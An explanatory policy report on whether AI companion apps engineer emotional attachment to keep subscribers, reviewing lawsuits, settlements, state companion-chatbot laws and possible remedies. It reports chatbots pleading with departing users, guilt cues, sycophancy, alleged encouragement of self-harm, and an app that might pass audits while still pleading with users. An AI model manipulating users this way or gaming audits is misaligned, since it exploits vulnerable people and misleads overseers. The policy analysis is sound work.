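The most serious accusation is that a company chose a feature because the pain of losing a companion would keep people paying. No company has said this in the papers and statements described here, but that is weak evidence of innocence, because companies choose what to publish and would be unlikely to publish that. Stronger evidence for the accusation would be a memo comparing cancellations among attached and unattached users, followed by a decision to increase attachment, or a test that counted users' distress at leaving as a success. A company could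 help clear itself by releasing tests showing that it removed such a feature even though it raised retention.

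## What regulators and courts have penalised

Among the cases relevant to AI companions, the largest penalty by far was for making a subscription hard to cancel. Regulators and juries have also penalised addictive design and the misuse of personal data. No regulator or court appears to have treated a chatbot's guilt-inducing message or clingy goodbye as unlawful in itself.

The cases have reached different stages. A complaint contains only allegations. In a settlement, a company pays or changes its conduct, usually without admitting wrongdoing. A verdict is a finding, though a higher court may overturn it.

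| Conduct at issue | Case | Position in December 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sign-ups and hard cancellation | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Amazon | Settled in September 2025 | $2.5 billion |
| Misleading guarantee and hard cancellation | FTC against Match | Settled in August 2025, without the claims about fake romantic interest | $14 million |
| Addictive design | A young woman against Meta and Google | Jury verdict in March 2026, which Meta has appealed | $6 million |
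| Unlawful use of personal data | Italian data authority against Replika's maker | Fine in 2025 | €5 million |
| Harm to children | Kentucky against Character.AI | Undecided | None yet |
| Unsafe advice and abuse of users' trust | Eight US states against OpenAI | Undecided | None yet |

### Amazon and hard cancellation

The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its delivery and video membership, without their consent, and had deliberately made it difficult to cancel. It relied on the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires a company that renews subscriptions automatically to disclose the terms, get consent before charging and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

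On 17 September 2025 the court denied Amazon's request to win without a trial, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The judge also found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, but left the dispute over cancellation for a jury. Amazon settled eight days later, before the jury reached a decision, on the second day of a trial that the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says was expected to last 30 days.

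In a settlement with the FTC, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. It must let customers cancel Prime by the same method they used to join and offer a clear button for declining it. The FTC ruled out a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping". This is the closest the settlement comes to regulating an emotional appeal, since the wording makes refusal feel foolish. But the button also obscured what the customer was refusing, which is easier to object to in law.

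Amazon maintains that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also said the settlement largely matched the sign-up and cancellation process it had used for several years (California Insider, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*). If so, the order prevents Amazon from returning to its old design more than it changes the current one.

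### Match and the stranger who likes you

The FTC's case against Match, which runs the dating site Match.com, involved methods closer to those of a companion app. In 2019 the agency alleged that Match had sent non-paying users alerts about "likes" or "favorites" that seemed to come from real people but were fraudulent. Match did this to sell subscriptions, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Secures $14 Million Settlement with Match Group over Deceptive Subscription Practices*. A lonely user who subscribed to find out who liked them would have been paying in the hope of a relationship and might have found a scammer.

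The Match case is the closest precedent for an AI companion that sells subscriptions through affection. Like Match's alerts, Paradot's paywalled memories raise the user's interest with a personal message, then require her to pay to read the rest.

In 2022, however, the court dismissed the FTC's claims about the alerts, citing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which usually prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. The fraudulent messages had come from other users' accounts.

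The case continued on other grounds, including Match's guarantee of six free months for subscribers who failed to "meet someone special". In August 2025, Match agreed to pay $14 million for refunds. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that Match must also disclose the guarantee's conditions, stop retaliating against customers who dispute charges and make cancellation simple. Match admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025).

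A companion app would find the Section 230 defence harder to use, because the company's own model writes the messages. But the FTC would also find it harder to show that those messages were deceptive. Match's alerts implied that a real person was interested, which is either true or false. A user who reads "I miss you" from an AI companion already knows that no person sent it, so the FTC would have to explain what she was misled about. Claims about memory would be easier to challenge, because the agency could compare them with how the product performs. For example, an app might advertise "infinite" memory when its character forgets the name of a user's sister.

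### Meta, Google and addictive design

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles County Superior Court found Meta and Google negligent in a case about harm from using a product too much, rather than from paying for it too long. The 20-year-old plaintiff, whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

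Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's suit alleged, among other things, that the companies had failed to warn users about the risks. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each. It found that the companies had acted with malice, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

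Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than what people had posted. In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' request for a new trial, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content" (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). There seems to have been no appeal ruling by December.

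If the verdict survives, it could matter for companion apps in two ways. Daily rewards, relationship levels and notifications are design features much like autoplay, so plaintiffs could challenge them without relying on anything a character wrote. Negligence also doesn't require intent to harm, so a company whose model learned to act possessively as a by-product of training could still be liable if it should have foreseen the danger and failed to take reasonable care.

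Plaintiffs would still have to prove an injury and connect it to the design. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley's mental health. An adult who pays for an AI companion each month and dreads losing it might have no comparable injury to show, even if she wishes she could stop.

### Replika in Italy and the inquiry in Washington

The clearest example of a regulator fining the maker of a companion app comes from Italy. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, which makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. But the authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 under Europe's data protection law, partly for poor age checks. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, describes age verification as the most immediate legal test for companion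 platforms.

Luka could therefore have avoided the fine by checking ages and handling data lawfully, without making Replika any less clingy. Separately, TIME's *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* reports that technology ethics groups asked the FTC to act against Replika for deceptive marketing. Their complaint is an accusation by campaigners, not a case brought by the agency.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm, particularly to children. The answers could provide some of the missing evidence on whether companies build attachment to keep customers. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.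 Such an inquiry may lead to a report or a legal case, or end without either.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that his conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling removed an obstacle for later plaintiffs, but the parties settled before a court decided whether the company was responsible. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms, so no court ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

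Kentucky sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in January 2026. (Daniel De Freitas is not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas.) The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the characters were designed to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It also alleges that the product offers a false personal relationship to children who can't reliably distinguish real friends from artificial ones. These allegations come close to describing engineered attachment, though the complaint also covers sexual content, drugs and self-harm.

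Kentucky cites the founders' earlier work at Google on a conversational model that Google had declined to release as evidence of what they knew. It also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". If the allegations are true, they show haste and a disregard for known risks, but not that anyone chose a feature because attached users would be slower to leave.

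In October 2026 Kentucky released parts of the complaint that it had blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that these parts describe chats from 2025 in which characters insulted users and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi tried the app and couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The allegations are extremely serious, but insulting users doesn't fit well with trying to keep them.

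On 12 October Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows an American company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. On 4 November the court approved rules for bidding, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

Character.AI holds users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Users may have shared these because they trusted the company, but a buyer could soon use them to persuade users to stay. Earlier consumer cases didn't have to consider this problem. Forty attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, asked for protections in any sale, saying that a new owner could reverse the limits Character.AI had placed on children's chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the states'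 investigation had identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law.

### Trust as an allegation against OpenAI

General-purpose assistants now face lawsuits too. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that the company also faces dozens of private suits.

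OpenAI responded that it had built protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards.

The state cases rely on consumer protection law, even though Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of posing as a "fake friend". *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents Arizona's case as one about misleading people over ChatGPT's safety. A court could find that OpenAI made false promises about safety without ruling on whether a company may encourage users to feel close to its product.

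In March 2026, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a suit over children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal.

### Why a guilt cue is hard to punish

Suppose an AI companion tells a subscriber that it will be alone without her, but she can cancel in two taps. The plea may upset her more than a long series of cancellation screens would. ROSCA is poorly suited to addressing such a plea because it requires a simple way to stop the charges, which she already has.

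The Amazon order bars a cancellation process that is "difficult, costly, or time-consuming". A lawyer could argue that a process is difficult if it requires a user to reject a character she loves. That would be a new interpretation, and the order binds only Amazon. The argument would also depend on where the character asks her to stay. A message on the cancellation screen is part of the process, but one in an ordinary chat may not be.

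The FTC Act covers more kinds of conduct. Its ban on deception lets the agency act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A chatbot's message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" might be deceptive if users took it literally. The company could answer that users knew they were talking to software and had chosen the character partly for its dramatic style.

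The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, one plea to stay delayed people by an average of 26 seconds, and they could have closed the chat. Months of unwanted payments would be a much larger injury, but the agency would have to show that the pleas caused them. No published experiment has tracked whether people who receive these pleas later renew their subscriptions.

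A case involving children would be easier to bring, since a child may be less able to recognise or resist a product's emotional appeal. In December 2025 attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to major AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Thomson Reuters (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they also objected to outputs that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. The letter shows that officials regard dependence as a harm, but it isn't a ruling that encouraging it is illegal.

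The campaign group Public Citizen goes further in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), arguing that the relationships people form with AI companions create risks that make the products "unsafe and defective", especially for children. If courts agreed, a company could be liable for users' attachment whether it had planned that attachment, trained for it by accident or merely given users what they wanted. That would close the gap in the law, but it would also threaten products that many adults knowingly choose and find comforting. Newer laws specifically for companion chatbots may offer a narrower way to deal with guilt cues.

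### What internal documents have revealed

The Amazon and Match cases produced evidence about motives that audits can't provide. Amazon employees described selling subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" and called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Swipes Left on Match Group's Deceptive Advertising and Cancellation Practices* quotes an internal Match presentation that described the cancellation process as "hard to find, tedious, and confusing" and said members often thought they had cancelled when they hadn't.

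These remarks are good evidence that some people at both companies knew about the problem, but weaker evidence of what the companies as a whole intended. An employee who complains about a design may be trying to get it changed, and an agency naturally publishes the most damaging remarks it finds. To establish why the companies kept the design, a court would need to know who received the warnings and what they did about them.

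Nothing as direct has emerged about attachment in companion apps. Because the families settled with Character.AI, no jury saw its records on user retention. Kentucky's case could still reveal more, as could the cases against OpenAI, if they get far enough for the states to examine internal tests.

The cases also don't show how common any of this conduct is. Regulators have limited staff and tend to pursue large companies, serious injuries and violations they expect to prove. A small companion app could send pleading messages to every departing user for years without regulators noticing. The lack of a case about these messages is therefore weak evidence of how often companies use them, and Amazon's settlement doesn't show how many other subscriptions are hard to cancel.

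### Whether the penalties are large enough

Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was one of the largest in the FTC's history. It equalled less than three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which exceeded $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Most of those subscribers presumably wanted what they were paying for, so the comparison understates the penalty.

The settlement works out to about $71 for each of the 35 million people affected, a little less than five monthly Prime payments at the 2025 price of $14.99. If the average affected customer made five or more unwanted payments, Amazon took in more from the conduct than it paid to settle. One unwanted annual renewal, at $139, would have brought in almost twice the settlement amount per person. The FTC didn't publish the average number of unwanted payments, and Amazon's profit would have been lower than its revenue because members also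 use the service.

A company considering such a design would also weigh its chance of being caught. If it saw a 50% chance of a $71 penalty per customer, the expected cost would be about $36, or less than two and a half payments. Einav and colleagues estimate that an inattentive subscriber makes about four and a half extra payments before she notices, which would more than cover that cost. A settlement of this size would therefore discourage a company that was sure of being caught, but perhaps not one that thought it had a good chance of escaping a penalty.

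The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for guilt cues, because they bring in so little money. In the earlier example of an advertising-funded app, a hint at every goodbye added about 6 cents to a user's lifetime value. If it also cut monthly churn from 10% to 9.9%, it would add another 10 cents, and the company would gain about $160,000 across a million such users. A penalty as large as Match's $14 million would outweigh that gain if the chance of having to pay it were just over 1%.

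Attachment as a whole could be worth far more. If it halved the same app's churn to 5%, each user's value would rise from $10 to $20, and a million users would bring in an extra $10 million. A $14 million penalty would outweigh that gain only if the company expected more than about a 70% chance of having to pay it. Moderate fines could discourage particular phrases, if the law covered them, but still leave companies with a strong reason to make users more attached to the product.

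For the social media companies, the number of lawsuits matters more than the size of one award. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the $6 million award minuscule for companies worth trillions of dollars. But about 5,700 similar suits were pending in California's state and federal courts in June. If each ended in an award of that size, the total would be about $34 billion. Not all of them will, since the cases vary and many will fail or settle for less, but the potential total gives Meta good reason to fight a verdict it could easily afford.

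Character.AI had much less to lose. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while in 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing alone. These figures come from its chief executive's court declaration, reported by 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

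Kentucky wants Character.AI to hand over its profits as well as pay penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. There may be no profits to take, because the chief executive told the bankruptcy court that the company had always struggled to make money. A fine does little to deter a company that expects either to grow enormously or to run out of money, since it can't lose more than it has. One way to address this is to sue executives personally. The FTC's settlement with Amazon also covered two of its executives, and Kentucky's suit names both of Character.AI's founders, who returned to Google in 2024.

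## Ways to change the incentives

A fine changes what a company expects to lose if regulators catch it. Other remedies change what the company gains from users' attachment, or restrict how it may create that attachment. These remedies act on different links in the argument that churn pushes companies toward attachment: a product's appeal fades (link 1), losing users hurts revenue (link 2), attachment slows the loss of users (link 3), attachment is cheaper to build than usefulness (link 4), and companies therefore build it (link 5). None of the remedies targets link 1, because no law can stop people from tiring of a product.

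American states have moved fastest. Twelve had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some provisions require companies to disclose information to users, while others forbid certain behaviour.

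### Reminders that the companion is a machine

All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not be given more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

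California's SB 243 requires less. According to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies must notify adults that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

These reminders are meant to weaken link 3. WSKG (2025) quotes the New York lawmaker Alex Bores, who argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing doesn't change how their brains respond.

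The evidence so far favours Luria. People in the month-long British trial knew they were talking to an AI and still became sadder about losing it. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned reminders and then measured attachment, so Bores could still be right that repetition helps. But few people would see a reminder that appears every three hours, since even Character.AI's active users average less than three hours a day.

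Telling users about the tactics a product uses to keep them might work better than telling them they are talking to a machine, since people seem less likely to stay out of curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that a one-off disclosure can't deal with risks that build up over the course of a relationship. They recommend "protective friction", or deliberately slowing users down.

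An earlier version of SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An industry coalition opposed the bill, and the final law has no such rule. It also doesn't ban guilt cues.

### Bans on guilt cues

Newer laws restrict what a companion may say, which acts directly on link 5. They protect only minors. The table covers four of them.

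| Law | Starts | What it restricts when a minor wants to leave | Does it cover "one more thing"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy | Probably not |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | Arguably, if it prolongs an emotional relationship |
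| New York S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Emotional appeals, at any point in a conversation | Probably not |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Probably |

The wording comes from the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546*, Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The last column is an interpretation that no court has tested.

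In the farewell experiments, people kept talking longest after messages that hinted at something unsaid, and these messages did not increase their wish to leave. A company could therefore obey Oregon's rule on guilt by switching to such hints, which are more effective. California's rule is harder to evade because it applies to what a message does, whichever emotion it uses.

The penalties are large compared with the gain. In the earlier example, a hint at every goodbye was worth at most about 16 cents per user. California can fine a company up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, which is about what the company would gain from using those hints on 31,000 users. New York's limit is $25,000 per violation.

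The laws also differ on whether intent matters. Oregon's rule on rewards and affirmations covers only those given "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or maximising time, but Chai's reward model could have learned to favour praise without anyone having that purpose. New York's law covers whatever the chatbot generates, so a company can't excuse a plea as a by-product of training. Connecticut goes further. Tobey and colleagues report that a company there may not offer a companion to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

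California's new law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, but most of its own duties don't begin until 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January, as is usual for California laws, children will lose SB 243's three-hour reminders six months before the stronger protections begin.

The focus on minors fits poorly with the evidence and with companies' sources of revenue. The farewell experiments and month-long trials studied adults, and adults probably pay for most subscriptions. A company could stop its characters from pleading with teenagers but let them keep pleading with adults.

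In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that cover adults too. The draft barred companies from making dependence a design goal, required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and prohibited providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. A chatbot that pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye might count as obstructing them, although a company could argue that the rule concerns only the exit button. The ban on making dependence a goal would be hard to enforce where a company did not intend users to become attached.

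The European Union is preparing a Digital Fairness Act against deceptive and addictive design. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, expected a proposal in the second half of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the Act won't bind companies soon. Goutbeek, who works at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, wants the Act to include a duty of care for AI used in emotionally sensitive settings. He thinks existing EU law is mostly sound in principle but hard to enforce, because the harm happens in private conversations and affects users unevenly.

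### Cancelling and renewing

Rules on payment strengthen link 2, because a company that can't rely on subscribers who forget to cancel loses more when its product stops being interesting.

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC can still bring individual cases under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, as it did against Amazon. The rule would have changed little for apps that sell subscriptions through Apple's and Google's stores, where cancelling already takes a few taps.

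Making cancellation easy doesn't help people who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more than the effort of cancelling, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. One remedy is periodic re-enrolment, in which a subscription ends after a set period unless the subscriber chooses to renew it.

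Asking subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew would cut the extra revenue from inattention by an estimated 45%, or by 48% if the real cause is the bother of cancelling. Under the inattention model, a service that would earn $100 from fully attentive subscribers earns about $187 on average, and the six-month choice would reduce that to about $148. As with the study's other estimates, the real effect could be smaller.

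At the 21% monthly churn estimated earlier for the median AI app, only about a quarter of subscribers would still be paying when the first renewal choice came at six months. Einav and colleagues suggest a version that may suit digital products better, in which a company must ask for renewal once an account has been dormant for some time. Such a rule would probably affect many subscribers, since RevenueCat found that most monthly renewals come from people who haven't opened the app recently.

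Re-enrolment could also make companies rely more on attachment. The subscriber in the earlier example pays $10 a month for an app that stops being worth its price in month three. If she notices the charge in only 18% of months, she makes about 4.5 payments in six months on average, so attachment that keeps her for all six adds about 1.5 payments, or $15. If re-enrolment makes her notice every charge, she makes only two payments without attachment, so attachment adds four, or $40, nearly three times as much.

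The reward for making the app more useful rises by the same amount, since that would also keep her for six months. Whether the company invests in usefulness or emotional attachment depends on which is cheaper to build (link 4). No study has measured whether companies respond this way, but the risk is a good reason to combine re-enrolment with a ban on emotional appeals in renewal notices. Without the ban, the company might have her companion ask whether she wants to renew.

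Companies could get around a rule requiring subscribers to actively renew by selling annual plans in the first week, before the novelty fades. If the rule applied only to dormant accounts, one "I miss you" notification might get a user to open the app for a minute and restart the inactivity period. The rule would also make subscriptions somewhat less convenient, and users who missed a renewal notice could find their companion gone. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* (2023) notes that requiring a choice every month would eliminate excess payments but also the convenience of subscribing, while a six-month interval would keep much of that convenience.

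### Taking a companion elsewhere

If subscribers could take their chat history and their companion's memories and character profile to another app, they would lose less by leaving, which would weaken link 3. Goutbeek argues that attachment to one AI system keeps users from leaving, much as having all their friends on Facebook does. This suggests that portability would help competition.

The law provides only part of this. European data protection law lets people obtain the data they have provided in a machine-readable form, but this covers what they typed more clearly than what the app inferred about them. California's SB 1119 requires conversations to be kept in a "usable and exportable form" only if they indicate a child's self-harm or risk of self-harm.

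There is little evidence that portability would work. Some users do want it, as shown by teenagers who copied old chats into new accounts and adults who tried to rebuild GPT-4o. The main difficulty is that the copy may not behave like the original. A company could also comply with an export rule and still provide files that no rival could use. Portability would create a new privacy risk too, because a blackmailer or a controlling partner could use a single file containing years of intimate conversations.

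Portability may also move users' attachment to another company's product without reducing it. That could still help users if companies then had to compete by treating them better.

Lawmakers have chosen to limit chatbots' memory for children. SB 1119 turns off a chatbot's use of earlier conversations by default, and only a parent can turn it back on. New York's law bars a chatbot from using a child's health information or personal matters learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

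A chatbot that follows New York's rule couldn't remember a child's nut allergy when suggesting a recipe or, more seriously, use what the child said last week about wanting to die. California exempts information needed for a child's safety, but New York's definition has no such exception. The rule's benefit may also be small, since memory had little effect on attachment over the four weeks of the British trial.

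### Limits on time and advertising

SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots, unless a parent changes the settings. Such limits reduce what an advertising-funded company earns from keeping a user, so they weaken link 2.

Ichihashi and Kim call such a limit a "digital curfew", and in their model it can make users better off. In the earlier example, cutting a user's available time from 1 unit to 0.6 makes a single platform reduce its addictiveness from 0.31 to zero, and her net benefit rises from zero to 0.15. If the limit is 0.3, her benefit is only 0.11, because she has too little time to enjoy a harmless product. The theory therefore supports moderate limits, but a legislature can't use it to work out how many hours to allow.

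A limit changes incentives much less for a company that charges a flat fee. The subscriber who chats for 80 hours a month leaves the company a margin of $2. A two-hour daily limit would hold her to about 60 hours and raise the margin to $4, giving the company even more reason to keep her paying. Children could also get around the limit by using several companies' apps, and it might cut off an upset child mid-conversation.

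Restricting advertising is a more direct way to reduce the reward for long conversations. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) proposes banning undisclosed promotion in emotional exchanges, even when users pay for the app. Figueroa concedes that each instance may do only trivial economic harm but argues that the effect becomes large at scale. The ban would stop a companion from presenting a paid perfume recommendation as a friend's advice. It wouldn't change the incentive to prolong conversations, because labelled adverts also earn more when users stay longer.

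Goutbeek's proposal to restrict advertising on AI products used for emotional or therapeutic purposes would change that incentive. But it would be difficult to apply to ChatGPT, where someone may ask about a spreadsheet and then about her divorce. OpenAI would have to monitor conversations closely to detect when they became intimate. It could also get around the restriction by showing her adverts the next time she asked about a spreadsheet.

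SB 1119 bans using personal information from children's chats to target adverts at them, but it allows adverts based on an interest in goods or services that a child expresses during the session. Wider limits on adverts would leave less money for free services, so lonely people who can't afford a subscription could lose access. Companies that replaced adverts with subscriptions would still profit from users who dread leaving.

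### Changes inside companies

Companies could also choose between versions of a model by asking users for approval after four weeks instead of after one chat. The warm versions' advantage in the British trial shrank over the month, so a company that did this would see much less reason to prefer warmth. This acts on link 5, particularly where training produces attachment that nobody planned.

Testing for longer isn't enough, because the warm versions were still ahead at the end, and the setting users liked most also had the most separation distress. The company would also need to ask users, including those who had left, whether they felt understood, whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and how they would feel about stopping. Retention after 30 days, which Chai used, measures none of this. A month of testing would also delay improvements, which is a disadvantage when rivals release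 new models every few weeks.

Outcome-based pricing would change link 2 by charging for results instead of access. It could work for a headshot or a finished piece of code, where the company gets paid even if the customer never returns.

Choosing an outcome to pay for is much harder with companionship. The relief from loneliness after a chat doesn't build up, so a company paid for each short-term drop in loneliness would earn most from people who kept coming back lonely. The longer trials suggest that a company paid only for lasting improvement might earn very little. It would also have an incentive to turn away the people least likely to improve. There seem to be no published tests of such pricing for companion apps.

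Public-benefit status also acts on link 5, by letting directors put a social purpose ahead of some profit, but it doesn't specify which revenue to give up. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and began testing adverts in ChatGPT a few months later. The only evidence that the status helps is Flourish's clean record in the farewell audit.

Outside auditors could check what the product does by repeating the farewell test several hundred times on each app and publishing the rate of manipulative replies. A good standard would fix some weaknesses of the original audit by sampling messages from the middle of conversations, using accounts with months of history, and testing cancellation screens and next-day notifications. It should count hints that the user should stay as well as direct pleas. Goutbeek suggests independent ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, the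 European programme that crash-tests cars and publishes the results for buyers.

California's audits will be less revealing. SB 1119 requires a first audit by 2029 for chatbots already on the market, then one every two years. The auditor mainly reports on whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and the public sees only a high-level summary.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption would have covered Character.AI, whose revenue peaked at an annual rate of about an eighth of that limit. Any fixed test also gives companies a reason to train their apps to pass it. An app could learn to answer "I think I'll log off now" politely but still plead with someone who writes "my boyfriend's here".

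### The case against intervening

An adult who wants a jealous AI boyfriend may reasonably ask why a legislature should forbid it. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that chatbot bills "seek to regulate loneliness" and to define a healthy relationship with a machine. Laws meant for children also affect adults. In New York, a company must check users' ages before offering the restricted features. In California, it must determine a user's age or apply most of the children's protections to everyone. An adult who values privacy might have to prove her age to keep a companion that remembers her.

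Lonely users could lose something valuable if rules restrict warmth. In the GPT-4 experiment, a caring manner eased loneliness far more than a formal one. New York's law bars unprompted questions about a child's emotions, so a chatbot may not be able to ask a child who seems withdrawn how she is feeling. Extending that rule to adults would remove much of what helps them. This is a strong objection to banning warmth but a weak one to banning pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, because a companion can be kind and still let the user leave. Letting adults deliberately switch on possessive characters would answer most of the objection about choice.

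Manipulation is also difficult to define. "Sleep well, I'll miss you" might be polite or an attempt to arouse sympathy. While Washington's bill was pending, Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued that companies need objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, similarly questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins under New York's law. A company unsure of the answer may make its chatbot colder than the law requires.

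Rules can also favour large companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly records one group's complaint that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. The revenue exemption frees smaller companies from the audits, but they must still check ages, assess risks and build parental controls.

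| Remedy | Link affected | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the companion is an AI | 3 | Weak | Users already know |
| Bans on guilt cues | 5 | Good that the cues prolong chats; none on renewals | Protect only minors in US states, and may miss the hint |
| Easy cancellation | 2, which it strengthens | Moderate, from other subscriptions | Doesn't help people who have forgotten they are paying |
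| Re-enrolment every six months | 2, which it strengthens | Moderate, from models of other subscriptions | May increase the reward for attachment |
| Export of memories and characters | 3 | Weak | The copy may not feel like the same companion |
| Limits on memory for children | 3 | Weak | Can remove useful or protective information |
| Usage limits | 2 | Theory only | Flat-fee companies still gain from attachment |
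| Advertising limits | 2 | Mostly theory | Hard to tell when a conversation is intimate |
| Judging models after weeks | 5 | Moderate, from one large trial | Slow, and may still favour warmth |
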